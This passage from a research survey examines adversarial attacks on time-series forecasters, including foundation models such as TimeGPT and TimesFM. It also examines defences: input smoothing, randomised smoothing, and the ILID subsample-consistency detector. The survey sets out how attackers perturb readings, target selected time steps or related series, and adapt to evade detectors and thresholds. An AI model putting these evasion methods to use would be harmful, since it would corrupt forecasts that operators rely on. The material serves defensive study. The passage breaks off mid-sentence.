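The attack more than doubled TimeGPT's error on exchange rates but had almost no effect on its forecasts for the electricity transformer. In two of these rows, it reduced accuracy less than random noise did. Liu and colleagues concluded that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust than smaller ones. The exchange rate results fit that conclusion, but on the electricity transformer data TimeGPT's error rose by less than 2%, while those of iTransformer and TimesNet rose by about 6% and 11%. They suggested filtering the input before forecasting as a defence that needs less computation than adversarial training.

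Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six foundation models on eight datasets from fields including energy, weather, transport and health. They used PGD on models with usable gradients, and SimBA, a black-box attack that tries one change at a time and keeps those that help. The table shows the increase in error as a multiple of the clean error, so 1 means the error doubled. Each range covers the eight datasets.

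| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |

The figures for TimesFM are alarming, but the perturbations were not always small. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at ε times the variance of the window, with ε between 0.25 and 1, so the real size of the allowed change depends on the units. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees Celsius, the variance is 25, and even ε = 0.25 allows a change of 6.25 degrees per reading. In Fahrenheit, the same ε allows a change equivalent to 11.25 degrees Celsius. On series scaled to a variance of 1, the averages in the table still include results from changes as large as one standard deviation, which an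 operator might well notice on a chart.

On all eight datasets, SimBA did more damage than PGD to TimeMoE, which sends each input through a few of its many sub-networks. Much of TimeMoE's apparent robustness to PGD therefore probably comes from misleading gradients, and Zhang and colleagues also suspected that switching between sub-networks disrupts the gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another type of forecaster, where attacks without access to the model could cause at least 33% more MAE than PGD with small steps.

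Zhang and colleagues also steered forecasts towards chosen shapes, such as a reversed trend, a steady drift or a larger amplitude. Changing the whole forecast was easier than changing a short stretch of it. The most recent readings had the most influence on the attack, so an attacker may need to tamper only with those.

Longer windows made the models more accurate on clean data but easier to attack. Under PGD with half of the readings altered, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 readings increased the forecast error more than sevenfold. But in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) found that a smaller model trained on the series in question had less error under attack as the window grew from 48 to 120 readings. A longer window gives the model more context and the attacker more readings to change, and which effect is larger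 may depend on the model.

### Attacking only some time steps

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees household electricity readings as they arrive and alters the input at fewer than 10% of time steps. The forecaster gives an interval around each prediction, and the attacker alters the input when that interval is among the widest recent ones.

On the attacked steps, the RMSE was up to 2.42 times that produced by the method in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta, 2024), which chose when to attack without this information. This ratio was largest for small perturbations. On the dataset where it reached 2.42, it fell to about 1.6 at the largest perturbation limit tested.

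The attack seems to choose steps that are hard to forecast anyway. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe them as the steps where the model is most confident, but these steps have wide intervals, which normally indicate low confidence. The researchers also write that intervals widen when demand is volatile. Their tables don't give the clean error at these steps, so it is unclear how much of the 2.42 comes from the perturbation.

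The selective attack was also harder to detect. With the smallest BIM perturbation on one household's data, the F1 score of a detector based on the model's internal features fell from 0.434 to 0.248, mostly because the detector flagged many clean inputs. This would make sense if the attacker strikes when demand is volatile, because clean readings at such times also look unusual.

### Disagreement is a matter of degree

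A consistency test for a forecaster can keep the form s(x) = D(f(x), f(T(x))), where D could be the mean absolute error (MAE) between the two forecasts. But the L1 distance between two sets of class probabilities can't exceed 2, while the distance between two forecasts has no maximum and depends on the units. A difference of half a kilowatt is large for a house but negligible for a city, so the defender needs to scale the score or set a separate threshold for each series.

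A forecast also has no label to flip. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker must cross a clear decision boundary to fool a classifier, whereas even a small perturbation changes a forecast slightly. Whether an altered window counts as adversarial therefore depends on the definition. Su and colleagues require the clean error to be at most ξ and the error under attack to exceed γ. If γ is close to ξ, a test set will contain many attacks that do little harm and are hard to detect, so the detection rate depends partly on these cut-offs.

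A detector may have to pick up only a small shift in the forecasts. BIM raised the RMSE of Mode and Hoque's most sensitive network on power use by 25.9%, so it must have moved the forecasts by at least 25.9% of the network's ordinary RMSE. If the shifts did not on average bring the forecasts closer to the truth, they were at most about 76% of that RMSE, which is smaller than the network's usual error. A consistency test could still detect the attack, because it compares two forecasts with each other and not with the truth, but only if the transformation moves benign forecasts by much less.

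An adaptive attacker also has more room to compromise. Someone attacking a classifier gains nothing unless the label is wrong, but someone attacking a forecaster can accept a smaller error in exchange for a lower consistency score. A detection rate does not measure how much harm remains possible. A better measure is the worst error that passes the test,

max over x′ of L(f(x′), y), with Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε and s(x′) ≤ τ.

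A small error can also matter if it persists. If a forecast is 3% too low every day, a buyer who relies on it will be short of electricity every day, even if no single forecast looks odd.

### The true value arrives later

The operator of a forecasting model eventually receives a measurement for every value the model predicted, whereas the operator of an image classifier rarely learns the correct label. With hourly readings and a horizon of 96 steps, the first measurement arrives after one hour and the last after four days. The operator can keep a running record of errors, but an alarm based on them may come after someone has already acted on the forecast, while a consistency test can raise an alarm immediately.

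Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, used TimesFM to check measurements from a simulated power network. Their detector predicts the next reading from each sensor, waits for it to arrive and computes

g = zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z,

where z is the vector of differences between measured and predicted values, and Σ describes how those differences vary on clean data. For a single sensor, g is the squared error divided by its usual variance. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 and a reading misses its forecast by 1.5, g is 9, well above the threshold of 3.84 that gives 5% false alarms when errors follow a normal distribution.

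The detector reliably caught attacks designed to evade a conventional detector that relies on a model of the power network. But Anand and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the TimesFM detector. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who knew about it could also manipulate TimesFM's predictions.

Incoming measurements may also be false. In a replay attack, which Anand and colleagues also tested, the attacker records normal readings and replays them in a loop while the real system does something else. The forecast and the measurement can then agree because both come from the same recording. The later measurement is a reliable check only if it comes from a source the attacker doesn't control.

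### The same reading appears in many windows

With a window of 96 readings, each reading is an input to 96 successive forecasts, entering as the most recent value and moving back one place each time. Most attacks treat each window as a separate input, so they may raise Monday's noon reading in one window and lower it in the next. A defender who stores past readings can detect this by comparing the overlapping parts of two windows, because a stored reading should not change unless it is legitimately corrected.

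Su and colleagues therefore required one fixed change per reading, of at most 10% of its value. Their method sums the gradients from every window that contains the reading. They adapted older attacks to the same rule by randomly choosing one of the changes each attack had computed for the reading. The table shows the increase in MSE for TimesNet on road traffic data.

| Attack | Changes may differ between windows | One change per reading |
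|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| A method that first decides whether to push the forecast up or down | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| Su and colleagues' method | not applicable | 15.5% |

The constraint greatly weakened the attacks, though the older ones lost so much partly because they met it by choosing at random, which works poorly. Averaged over four models, the new method raised the MSE by 9.5% on traffic, 10.9% on transformer data and 25.7% on electricity consumption. An attacker altering readings as they arrive would probably do worse, because the method chooses each change using later readings and the true future values, which that attacker wouldn't have.

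Comparing overlapping windows does not detect an attacker who alters a reading once, at the meter, because every window that includes the reading contains the same false value. The comparison only prevents the attacker from giving the same reading different values in different windows.

The same experiment gives some support for comparing two forecasters. When the three older attacks in the table could vary between windows, they raised TimesNet's MSE by 60% to 105% but changed the MSE of three other models by between −3.5% and 2.0%. A second model would probably have disagreed with TimesNet on many of those windows. However, attacks transferred much better in Mode and Hoque's experiments. An attacker could also target both models at once, as with ensembles of classifiers.

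Overlap between windows also makes the defender's threshold harder to estimate. A thousand successive windows of 96 readings cover only 1,095 readings, enough for about eleven separate windows, so a quantile estimated from them is much less certain than one estimated from a thousand unrelated photographs. False alarms will tend to come in runs, because one odd but genuine reading appears in 96 successive windows.

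### Benign series drift

The defender sets τ on past benign data and assumes that future benign data will produce similar scores. This is often false for a series. Electricity demand, for example, changes with the seasons or when a household buys an electric car. If the forecasts become more sensitive to the transformation, more benign inputs score above τ and cause false alarms. If they become less sensitive, τ is too high and more attacks go undetected.

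Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues faced the same problem from the attacker's side. They argued that a fixed threshold would not work on streaming data, and recalculated theirs from recent interval widths at every step. A defender can do the same with consistency scores by flagging any that exceed, say, 95% of recent ones. Such a threshold adapts to the season, but it flags about 5% of windows even when nothing is wrong, or about 72 a day for one meter with a forecast every minute. An attacker can also raise the threshold by starting with tiny changes and increasing them slowly, until larger changes pass as normal.

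## Smoothing a forecaster's input (2022 to 2026)

Image filters are harder to use on a time series. Suppose the last four readings are 10, 10, 10 and 20. The jump to 20 may be real, or an attacker may have injected it. A median filter, which works well against isolated bright pixels in an image, replaces the last reading with the median of the last three, which is 10. A forecaster that simply repeats the latest value predicts 20 from the original series and 10 from the filtered one. The consistency score, the difference between the two forecasts, is 10 whether or not the jump is real, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Using the filtered forecast as the answer is no safer, because it removes an error of 10 if the jump is false but causes one if the jump is real.

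Unlike most pixels, which have neighbours on every side, the latest reading in a series has neighbours only in the past. After a jump from 10 to 20, one more reading would help, because the median of the three values around the jump would be 20 if the series stayed at 20 and 10 if it fell back. But the forecaster would have to wait for that reading, and the attacker could falsify it too. A mean, median or wavelet filter therefore has the least context for checking the newest readings, which are also the most useful to an attacker.

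Averaging also does little to reduce a perturbation that varies slowly, and an attacker who knows the filter can choose one. A three-point mean shrinks a perturbation of +1, −1, +1, −1 to a third of its size, but it leaves a perturbation of +1 on every reading unchanged.

### Predicting where a car will go

A self-driving car forecasts the positions of nearby vehicles from their last few seconds of movement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied an attacker who drives one of those vehicles. The attacker looks for a path that stays within 1 metre of a normal one, keeps speed and acceleration within ordinary ranges, and makes the forecast as wrong as possible. The sensor readings are accurate, because the attacker really drives this path. Across three models and three datasets, the attack raised the average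 distance between the predicted and true paths by 167%. In one simulated case, a car driving straight ahead in the next lane appeared to be changing lanes, and the self-driving car braked hard.

Su and colleagues' rule of one fixed change per reading holds automatically on the road, where it also makes the attack harder. On Apolloscape, an urban driving dataset, the attack raised the error by 239% when it targeted a single forecast, but by 142% when it had to mislead every forecast for three seconds.

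The adversarial paths changed acceleration often, which normal drivers rarely do. Zhang and colleagues therefore smoothed the paths, replacing each position with the mean of itself and the positions just before and after it. They also built two detectors, fitting both to normal and randomly perturbed paths, so neither needed adversarial examples. One was a support vector machine, a standard classifier, which used the size and direction of the acceleration. The other flagged a path if the variance of its acceleration exceeded a threshold. The variance rule worked better, detecting 88% of adversarial paths with 27% false positives. It can't distinguish adversarial paths from those of ordinary drivers who speed up and brake a lot.

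| Defence | Error under attack | Error on normal paths |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing every path | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing flagged paths only | −12% | +6% |
| Smoothing every path in training and in use, with random perturbations added in training | −26% | +11% |

Smoothing every path made normal forecasts much worse because the models were trained on unsmoothed paths. The detector avoids most of this harm by leaving 73% of normal paths unsmoothed.

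The value of even the second option depends on how common attacks are. On Apolloscape, errors under attack were about 3.4 times normal errors. Taking the percentages at face value, smoothing flagged paths would lower the average error only if more than about one path in eight were adversarial. But the average error doesn't account for crashes, and avoiding a single crash could justify a small loss of accuracy everywhere else.

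The 13% comes from tests in which the attacker knew about the smoothing and included it in the search. The detector had an easier test, because Zhang and colleagues describe no attack that deliberately keeps the variance of acceleration below the threshold. One of their examples suggests such attacks are possible. The attacker's path was smooth for most of its length, yet it hid a real lane change from the self-driving car for 2.5 seconds, and smoothing did not help.

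Comparing two models' forecasts might work better than smoothing. About 90% of the adversarial paths made for one model also raised the error of another, but the second model's error was on average only 16% to 65% of the first one's, depending on the pair. So the two forecasts would often disagree, at least until an attacker targeted both models.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the same defences on another set of driving data, nuScenes. These are the average errors in metres for AgentFormer, a model that generates several possible futures, when the attacker could move each position by up to half a metre:

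| Defence | Normal paths | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 5.09 |
| Smoothing every path | 2.40 | 4.43 |
| Smoothing flagged paths only | 2.08 | 4.45 |
| Adversarial training | 1.91 | 2.73 |

Smoothing every path raised normal error by 29% and cut error under attack by 13%, nearly the same as in the earlier study. Adversarial training did far better on both measures, but it had to be adapted to AgentFormer. The model draws random numbers to produce its different predicted futures, and this randomness obscured the gradient used to compute the training attacks. Cao and colleagues therefore replaced the random draw with its mean while computing each attack. They also trained on clean paths alongside the attacked ones.

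### Transforming the data before training

A defender can avoid the mismatch between training and use by transforming the training data too. Alemany and Pissinou (2020), in *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on a recurrent network, which processes a series one step at a time. The network was a classifier rather than a forecaster, and recognised twelve physical activities from 22 body-sensor measurements. They trained a separate version on each kind of transformed data and attacked each version with the Carlini-Wagner L∞ method.

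Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the 22 measurements with fewer combinations of them that keep most of their variation. Candlestick charting, borrowed from finance, reduces each stretch of readings to four summary values. The table gives the change in robustness at ε = 0.8 and the perturbation limit at which 30% of attacks succeeded. A higher limit means a more robust network.

| Transformation | Change in robustness | Limit for 30% success |
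|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.51 |
| PCA, 6 combinations | −60.98% | 0.34 |
| PCA, 11 combinations | +24.39% | 0.40 |
| PCA, 18 combinations | −43.90% | 0.76 |
| Moving average | −7.32% | 0.51 |
| Candlesticks | −60.98% | 0.11 |

Alemany and Pissinou estimated that about 9 to 11 numbers are enough to describe the data. They concluded that a transformation helps only if it reduces the input to about that many numbers without losing important information. Keeping fewer removes information the network needs, while keeping more gives the attacker extra directions in which to change the input.

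The second column of figures doesn't support this explanation. By that measure, PCA with 11 combinations made the network easier to attack than no transformation did, and PCA with 18 made it harder. The experiment also used only one person's recordings and one network. Its results are more dependable for the two transformations that smooth or summarise a series over time. On both measures, the moving average didn't help and candlesticks did harm.

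### Averaging forecasts over noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing averages the forecasts instead of the readings. The defender makes many copies of the window, adds independent random noise to each, runs the forecaster on all of them and takes the mean:

g(x) = E[ f(x + η) ],

where each component of η comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This needs no retraining, and it comes with a guarantee. Suppose f always gives a forecast between a and b. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but if δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and f gives the same forecasts in the overlap. It follows that

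|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ (b − a) · (2Φ(‖δ‖ / 2σ) − 1),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the perturbation.

The bound holds for any network but can be loose. If forecasts range from 0 to 100 kilowatts, the noise is 2 kilowatts, and an attacker changes each of 96 readings by 0.1 kilowatts, then ‖δ‖ is 0.98 and the bound on the forecast's change is 19 kilowatts.

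The guarantee also limits only how far the forecast moves, so a forecast that was wrong before the attack can stay wrong. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) treats comparison with the model's own prediction as a practical advantage, because the operator can compute that prediction at the time of use. *TrajRS* (2026) instead offers a guarantee that predicted pedestrian paths stay within a safety distance of the real one. It estimates how often the predictions from noisy inputs fall within that distance. This is closer to what a driver needs to know, but the calculation uses the pedestrian's actual path, so it can certify only recorded cases, not a forecast in progress.

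Smoothing doesn't protect a linear forecaster. If f(x) = w·x, the noise averages out, so g(x) is also w·x and the attacker's perturbation δ still shifts the forecast by w·δ. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving almost linearly. To the extent that a forecaster behaves this way over the range of the noise, averaging can't protect it.

### Guarantees and results for whole distributions

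Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, extended the method to models that forecast a probability distribution. They measured change by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions, such as the old median and the new one. For very small perturbations, they proved that this distance, divided by ‖δ‖, is at most

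(1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr,

where φ is the standard normal density and G(r) is the probability that the smoothed forecast is r or less. If that forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the limit is simply s/σ. More noise does not lower the limit indefinitely, because it also spreads out the forecasts and so increases s.

They tested smoothing on DeepAR, a widely used neural forecaster, against the attack of Dang-Nhu and colleagues. The attacker used forecasts from the smoothed model, so this was an adaptive test. They also tried adding noise to the training data. The table gives the error at the last forecast step, as a fraction of the true values. An attack strength of 0.6 on the daily series corresponds to changing each of 56 readings by about 8%.

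| Series and attack strength | Ordinary model | Smoothed | Trained with noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily series, none | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| Daily series, 0.6 | 0.247 | 0.209 | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| Daily series, 1.2 | 0.415 | 0.366 | 0.394 | 0.333 |
| Traffic, none | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Traffic, 0.6 | 0.309 | 0.296 | 0.279 | 0.272 |
| Electricity, none | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
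| Electricity, 0.6 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.208 | 0.208 |

Smoothing alone helped somewhat on the daily series and made no difference on electricity. It raised the error on traffic by a quarter when there was no attack. Training with noise usually helped more and did not reduce normal accuracy, but it carries no guarantee.

A second experiment comes close to the example of 10, 10, 10, 20. Yoon and colleagues made a forecast, added one new reading that was either correct or false, forecast again, and compared the two forecasts for the same future times. For this test, they added noise only to the new reading and to the forecasts that DeepAR feeds back into itself, leaving the older history alone. On exchange rates, the relative difference between the two forecasts was:

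| New reading | Ordinary model | Smoothed | Trained with noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Twice the true value | 0.150 | 0.101 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| Ten times the true value | 0.391 | 0.347 | 0.190 | 0.178 |

The smoothed and noise-trained models reacted less to false readings, as intended, but this would make them worse for detection. A doubled reading moved the ordinary model's forecasts 50 times as far as a correct one did, compared with about four times for the smoothed model and three for the noise-trained one. A defender trying to detect false readings would therefore do better to compare forecasts from the ordinary model. However, its forecasts moved so much farther for the doubled reading partly because exchange rates rarely jump, and they would move just as far if a rate really doubled overnight.

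### Attacks through related series

Some models forecast many series together, such as the electricity use of ten customers, and use each one's history to predict the others. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, showed that an attacker can distort the forecast for one series without changing its history. The attack first computes the best perturbation for all the other series, then keeps it only for the few series with the largest total changes. A second version learns a probability distribution over which series to alter and by how much, while limiting the average number altered.

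DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR for several series, was tested on ten electricity series. Altering one of the nine other series raised the loss on the target series by 20%, and altering five raised it by 102%. A version of the attack that picks series at random, altering at most five on average, raised it by about 214%. The attacks leave the target's own history unchanged, so filtering that history would not remove the alterations.

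Liu and colleagues proved a guarantee for smoothing d series that holds for perturbations of any size. For every possible outcome, the probability that the forecast is at or below it changes by at most

(√d / σ) · ‖δ‖.

Probabilities can't change by more than 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing once ‖δ‖ reaches σ/√d, which is 0.32σ for ten series. An attacker can reach this size by changing each of 96 readings in one series by about 3% of the noise level σ.

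In the experiments, smoothing added little to training with noise. The table shows the loss on the electricity data under the first attack. The smoothed model was also trained with noise, so the difference between the third and fourth columns is due to smoothing alone. The last column shows results for a form of adversarial training.

| Series altered | No defence | Trained with noise | Smoothed as well | Trained against attacks |
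|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.295 | 0.283 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |

On road traffic data, training against attacks helped much more than smoothing. When all the attackable series were altered, the loss was 0.464 without a defence, 0.424 with smoothing and 0.197 with training against attacks.

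An attack of this kind might be easier to detect than to withstand. The defender could compare the joint forecast with one from a model that uses only the target's own history, because the attack would change only the joint forecast. But the two forecasts would also differ whenever the other series held real information about the target, which is the reason for using a joint model.

### The trajectory study of 2026

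Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, reported better robustness with little or no loss of normal accuracy. They averaged forecasts over 20 noisy copies of a vehicle's path. One method added noise to the positions, and the other added it to the driver's control inputs, such as acceleration, then recomputed the path to avoid turns no car could make. The table gives average errors in metres for the method that suited each model. These tests used noise of 0.25 metres without retraining, and the attacker could move positions by up to 1 metre.

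| Model and data | Normal | Normal, smoothed | Attacked | Attacked, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, driving simulator | 1.169 | 1.164 | 2.952 | 1.428 |
| ADAPT, German roundabouts | 0.537 | 0.494 | 0.747 | 0.569 |
| Trajectron++, driving simulator | 0.473 | 0.471 | 2.057 | 2.020 |
| Trajectron++, German roundabouts | 0.116 | 0.341 | 6.335 | 2.708 |

Normal accuracy held up in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the error nearly tripled, and retraining with noise lowered it to 0.300 at best.

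These results differ from the 2022 result partly because of the method. A three-point mean cuts the corner of a sharp turn, so it distorts the path in the same direction every time. Random noise pushes each copy in a different direction, and much of its effect cancels when the forecasts are averaged. The settings matter too. Zhang and colleagues reported one smoother, while Schumann and colleagues tried six combinations of method and noise level without retraining, and the good results come from the best of them. Across the six, ADAPT's normal error on roundabouts ranged from 0.494 to 3.541 metres.

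The attackers probably differed as well. The 2022 attacker accounted for the smoothing. Schumann and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed their attacks against the smoothed models, and their figures suggest they did not. For ADAPT in the simulator, the smoothed error was 1.558 metres when the attacker could move positions by half a metre and 1.428 metres when the limit was a full metre. An attacker with the larger limit can reuse any path allowed under the smaller one, so its best attack cannot be weaker. With the heaviest noise on positions, the attack lowered the error from 6.576 to 5.716 metres. The gains under attack are therefore best read as results against an attacker that did not adapt to the smoothing.

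Schumann and colleagues suggest measuring how much the forecasts from the noisy copies vary to gauge the model's uncertainty. The same measure could serve as a consistency score with almost no extra computation, since the system already computes all 20 forecasts, but they did not test it as a detector. Similar scores for image classifiers failed once attackers searched for inputs whose outputs stayed stable under noise, and an attacker could search for a path whose forecasts stay stable in the same way.

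## Comparing forecasts made from shortened inputs (2025 to 2026)

A defender can drop some of the readings in a window, rather than smooth them, and check whether forecasts made from different subsets of the readings agree. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called ILID that does this. It resembles the speech test of Yang and colleagues, which compares a transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole, but each of ILID's shortened inputs spans the full length of the window.

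### How the test works

ILID picks readings at regular intervals. With 480 hourly readings and a stride of 2, the odd-numbered readings form one subsample of 240 and the even-numbered readings form another. A stride of 3 gives three subsamples of 160 readings, and a stride of 4 gives four of 120. The model makes a forecast from each subsample. ILID then computes the Pearson correlation between every pair of forecasts a and b,

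r(a, b) = Σ (aₕ − ā)(bₕ − b̄) / √( Σ (aₕ − ā)² · Σ (bₕ − b̄)² ),

where ā and b̄ are the averages of the two forecasts. The correlation is 1 when the forecasts rise and fall in exact proportion and −1 when they move in exactly opposite directions. The score is the average over all pairs, and ILID flags the window if the score is too low.

Ma and colleagues set the threshold using only clean windows. In the main experiments, they used the second-lowest clean score, so that one clean window in the calibration set fell below the threshold. For TimeGPT forecasts of an electricity transformer's oil temperature, with a stride of 2, the threshold was 0.915.

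The test needs a model that accepts inputs of any length, as TimeGPT and TimesFM do. Many conventional forecasters have a fixed number of inputs, so one built for 480 readings can't take 240. ILID doesn't need the model's parameters, so it can be used with a commercial service. Ma and colleagues paid TimeGPT's provider $99 a month for 10,000 calls, so the two to four extra forecasts cost about two to four cents per window.

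ILID compares the subsample forecasts only with each other, not with the full-window forecast that the operator uses. It therefore works only when the perturbation still disturbs the subsamples and disturbs each one differently. If the perturbation had no effect on the subsamples, their forecasts would all be normal and would agree, so the attack would pass. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker tunes the perturbation to the full window, so its effect does not carry over reliably to shorter series, but this argument does not address the case where the effect disappears completely.

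### Results on energy data

Ma and colleagues tested ILID on three hourly series: the transformer temperatures, electricity use in northern Illinois, and national electricity use in Romania. They attacked TimeGPT, Time-LLM and TimesFM with the black-box method of Liu and colleagues. They set the threshold on the earlier windows of each series and tested it on the later ones. Cells with three figures show results for strides of 2, 3 and 4.

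| Model and series | Test windows | Stride | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT, transformer | 66 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.5%, 4.5%, 0% | 3.0%, 0%, 3.0% |
| TimeGPT, Romania | 82 | 2, 3, 4 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 7.3%, 3.7%, 6.1% |
| TimeGPT, Illinois | 134 | 2, 3, 4 | 4.5%, 5.2%, 0.7% | 4.5%, 2.2%, 0.7% |
| Time-LLM, transformer | 69 | 3 | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Time-LLM, Romania | 99 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
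| Time-LLM, Illinois | 113 | 4 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| TimesFM, transformer | about 100 | 3 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| TimesFM, Romania | about 100 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| TimesFM, Illinois | about 100 | 3 | 3.9% | 1.0% |

They also ran white-box attacks on TimesFM with the Illinois data, trying to pull every forecast value to zero. The black-box attack had lowered R² from 77.4% to 59.0%, and the white-box attacks lowered it further, to 43.5% with FGSM, 21.8% with BIM and 16.1% with PGD. ILID still missed none of the FGSM or BIM examples and only 1% of the PGD examples.

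The ILID experiments used fairly strong perturbations. The attack raised TimeGPT's mean absolute error on the transformer series by 28%, compared with 5% in Liu and colleagues' own tests, which limited the perturbation to 2% of the dataset's mean. Ma and colleagues report results only for a perturbation scale of 0.2, so it is unclear how well ILID detects subtler attacks.

A control with random noise would also have helped. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the attack draws a random signal, tests its effect on the forecast, and then shifts each reading either in the signal's direction or in the opposite one. An attacked window therefore looks much like a noisy one, and each subsample contains different noise. The white-box results suggest that ILID detects more than noise, since those attacks follow the model's gradient. But without the control, nobody knows how often an ordinary faulty meter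 would trigger ILID.

Ma and colleagues suggest that many of the attacks ILID missed were harmless, because they found that about 30% of the missed windows produced forecasts no worse than the clean ones. The attacks on the other 70% or so made the forecasts worse, sometimes much worse. In one Illinois window, the mean absolute error rose from 0.406 to 1.245, and in another from 0.686 to 1.277.

### What a few dozen windows can show

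With 66 test windows, a single error is 1.5%. The TimeGPT result on the transformer series with a stride of 2 therefore means one false alarm and two misses. Even if the windows were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from almost zero to 8% for false alarms and from 0.4% to about 10% for misses.

The windows aren't independent, because they overlap. Ma and colleagues took 132 windows of 480 readings from this series, but two years of hourly data contain about 17,500 readings, enough for only 36 windows without overlap. If they spaced the windows evenly, neighbouring windows share nearly three quarters of their readings.

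Calibration was unreliable too. On the Illinois data, the thresholds had flagged 0.7% of the earlier windows. They flagged 4.5% of the later clean windows at a stride of 2 and 5.2% at a stride of 3. For Time-LLM on the transformer series, the rate rose from 1.4% to 7.2%. The second-lowest of a few dozen scores is a poor estimate of a quantile, and the later data may also have differed from the earlier data.

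Even if the false positive rate is really 1.5%, it would be inconvenient. With one forecast an hour, each series would produce a false alarm about every 67 hours, and an operator with 1,000 meters would receive about 15 false alarms an hour.

A stricter threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. For TimesFM on the transformer series with a stride of 2, Ma and colleagues set the threshold to reject 1%, 2% or 3% of the calibration windows. ILID flagged 1.9%, 3.9% and 5.8% of clean test windows and missed 8.7%, 7.8% and 2.9% of attacks, respectively. With a stride of 3, it missed only 1.9% of attacks at 2.9% false positives, so the stride mattered as much as the threshold. The best stride varied between series, and a defender with no adversarial examples could not identify it in advance.

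Ma and colleagues also tried a moving threshold. Whenever ILID accepts a window, it replaces the oldest score in a store of recent scores with that window's score and recalculates the threshold. This cut misses from 7.3% to 6.1% for TimeGPT on the Romanian data. For TimesFM on the Illinois data, misses fell from 6.8% to 3.9%, but false positives rose from 1.0% to 2.9%.

Over a longer period, the moving threshold could cause more false alarms. If it is always the second-lowest score in the store, it can rise as old low scores drop out, but it can never fall, because every new score that enters is at least as high as the current threshold. If a change in season made clean forecasts less consistent, ILID would flag more clean windows, and the threshold wouldn't fall to correct for this because ILID doesn't store the scores of windows it flags.

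### What correlation leaves out

Pearson correlation does not depend on the level or scale of a forecast. The forecasts (10, 12, 14) and (20, 24, 28) have a correlation of exactly 1, although an electricity supplier would need twice as much power under the second. If an attack doubled the forecast from one subsample and left the other unchanged, ILID would measure perfect agreement.

Correlation can also exaggerate tiny differences. The forecasts (10.0, 10.1, 10.0) and (10.1, 10.0, 10.1) differ by only 0.1 at each step, yet their correlation is −1. A series that barely changes could therefore cause false alarms.

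Ma and colleagues tried two alternatives to Pearson correlation on the Illinois data, with TimesFM and a stride of 2. Both compute similarity as 1/(1 + d), where d is the Euclidean distance between forecasts in one and the Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences) in the other. Each missed 1.0% of attacks with no false positives, while Pearson correlation missed 6.8% with 1.0% false positives. They concluded that ILID does not depend on the choice of measure and used Pearson correlation for most experiments. But on the same windows, Pearson correlation missed seven attacks and each alternative missed one, which suggests that the choice matters, at least for this series.

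The Manhattan threshold also shows how closely the clean forecasts agreed. A similarity of 0.186 corresponds to a total distance of 4.38. If the forecasts had 48 steps, that is an average difference of 0.09 per step, while TimesFM's forecasts of this series missed the true values by 0.257 on average. Dropping half the readings therefore moved clean forecasts by much less than the model's ordinary error, as a consistency test for forecasts requires.

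### Which readings a stride can drop

When a model receives every second reading from hourly data (a stride of 2), its forecast advances two hours per step. The odd and even subsamples also start an hour apart. Ma and colleagues describe no correction for this, and without one, even perfect forecasts would disagree slightly. For a series that follows a pure daily sine wave, the average correlation between perfect forecasts over whole days would be about 0.97 with a stride of 2, 0.93 with 3 and 0.89 with 4. This may partly explain why TimeGPT's thresholds on the transformer series fell from 0.915 to 0.885 and then 0.787 as the stride grew.

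A long stride can remove the pattern that the forecast depends on. Suppose hourly demand is

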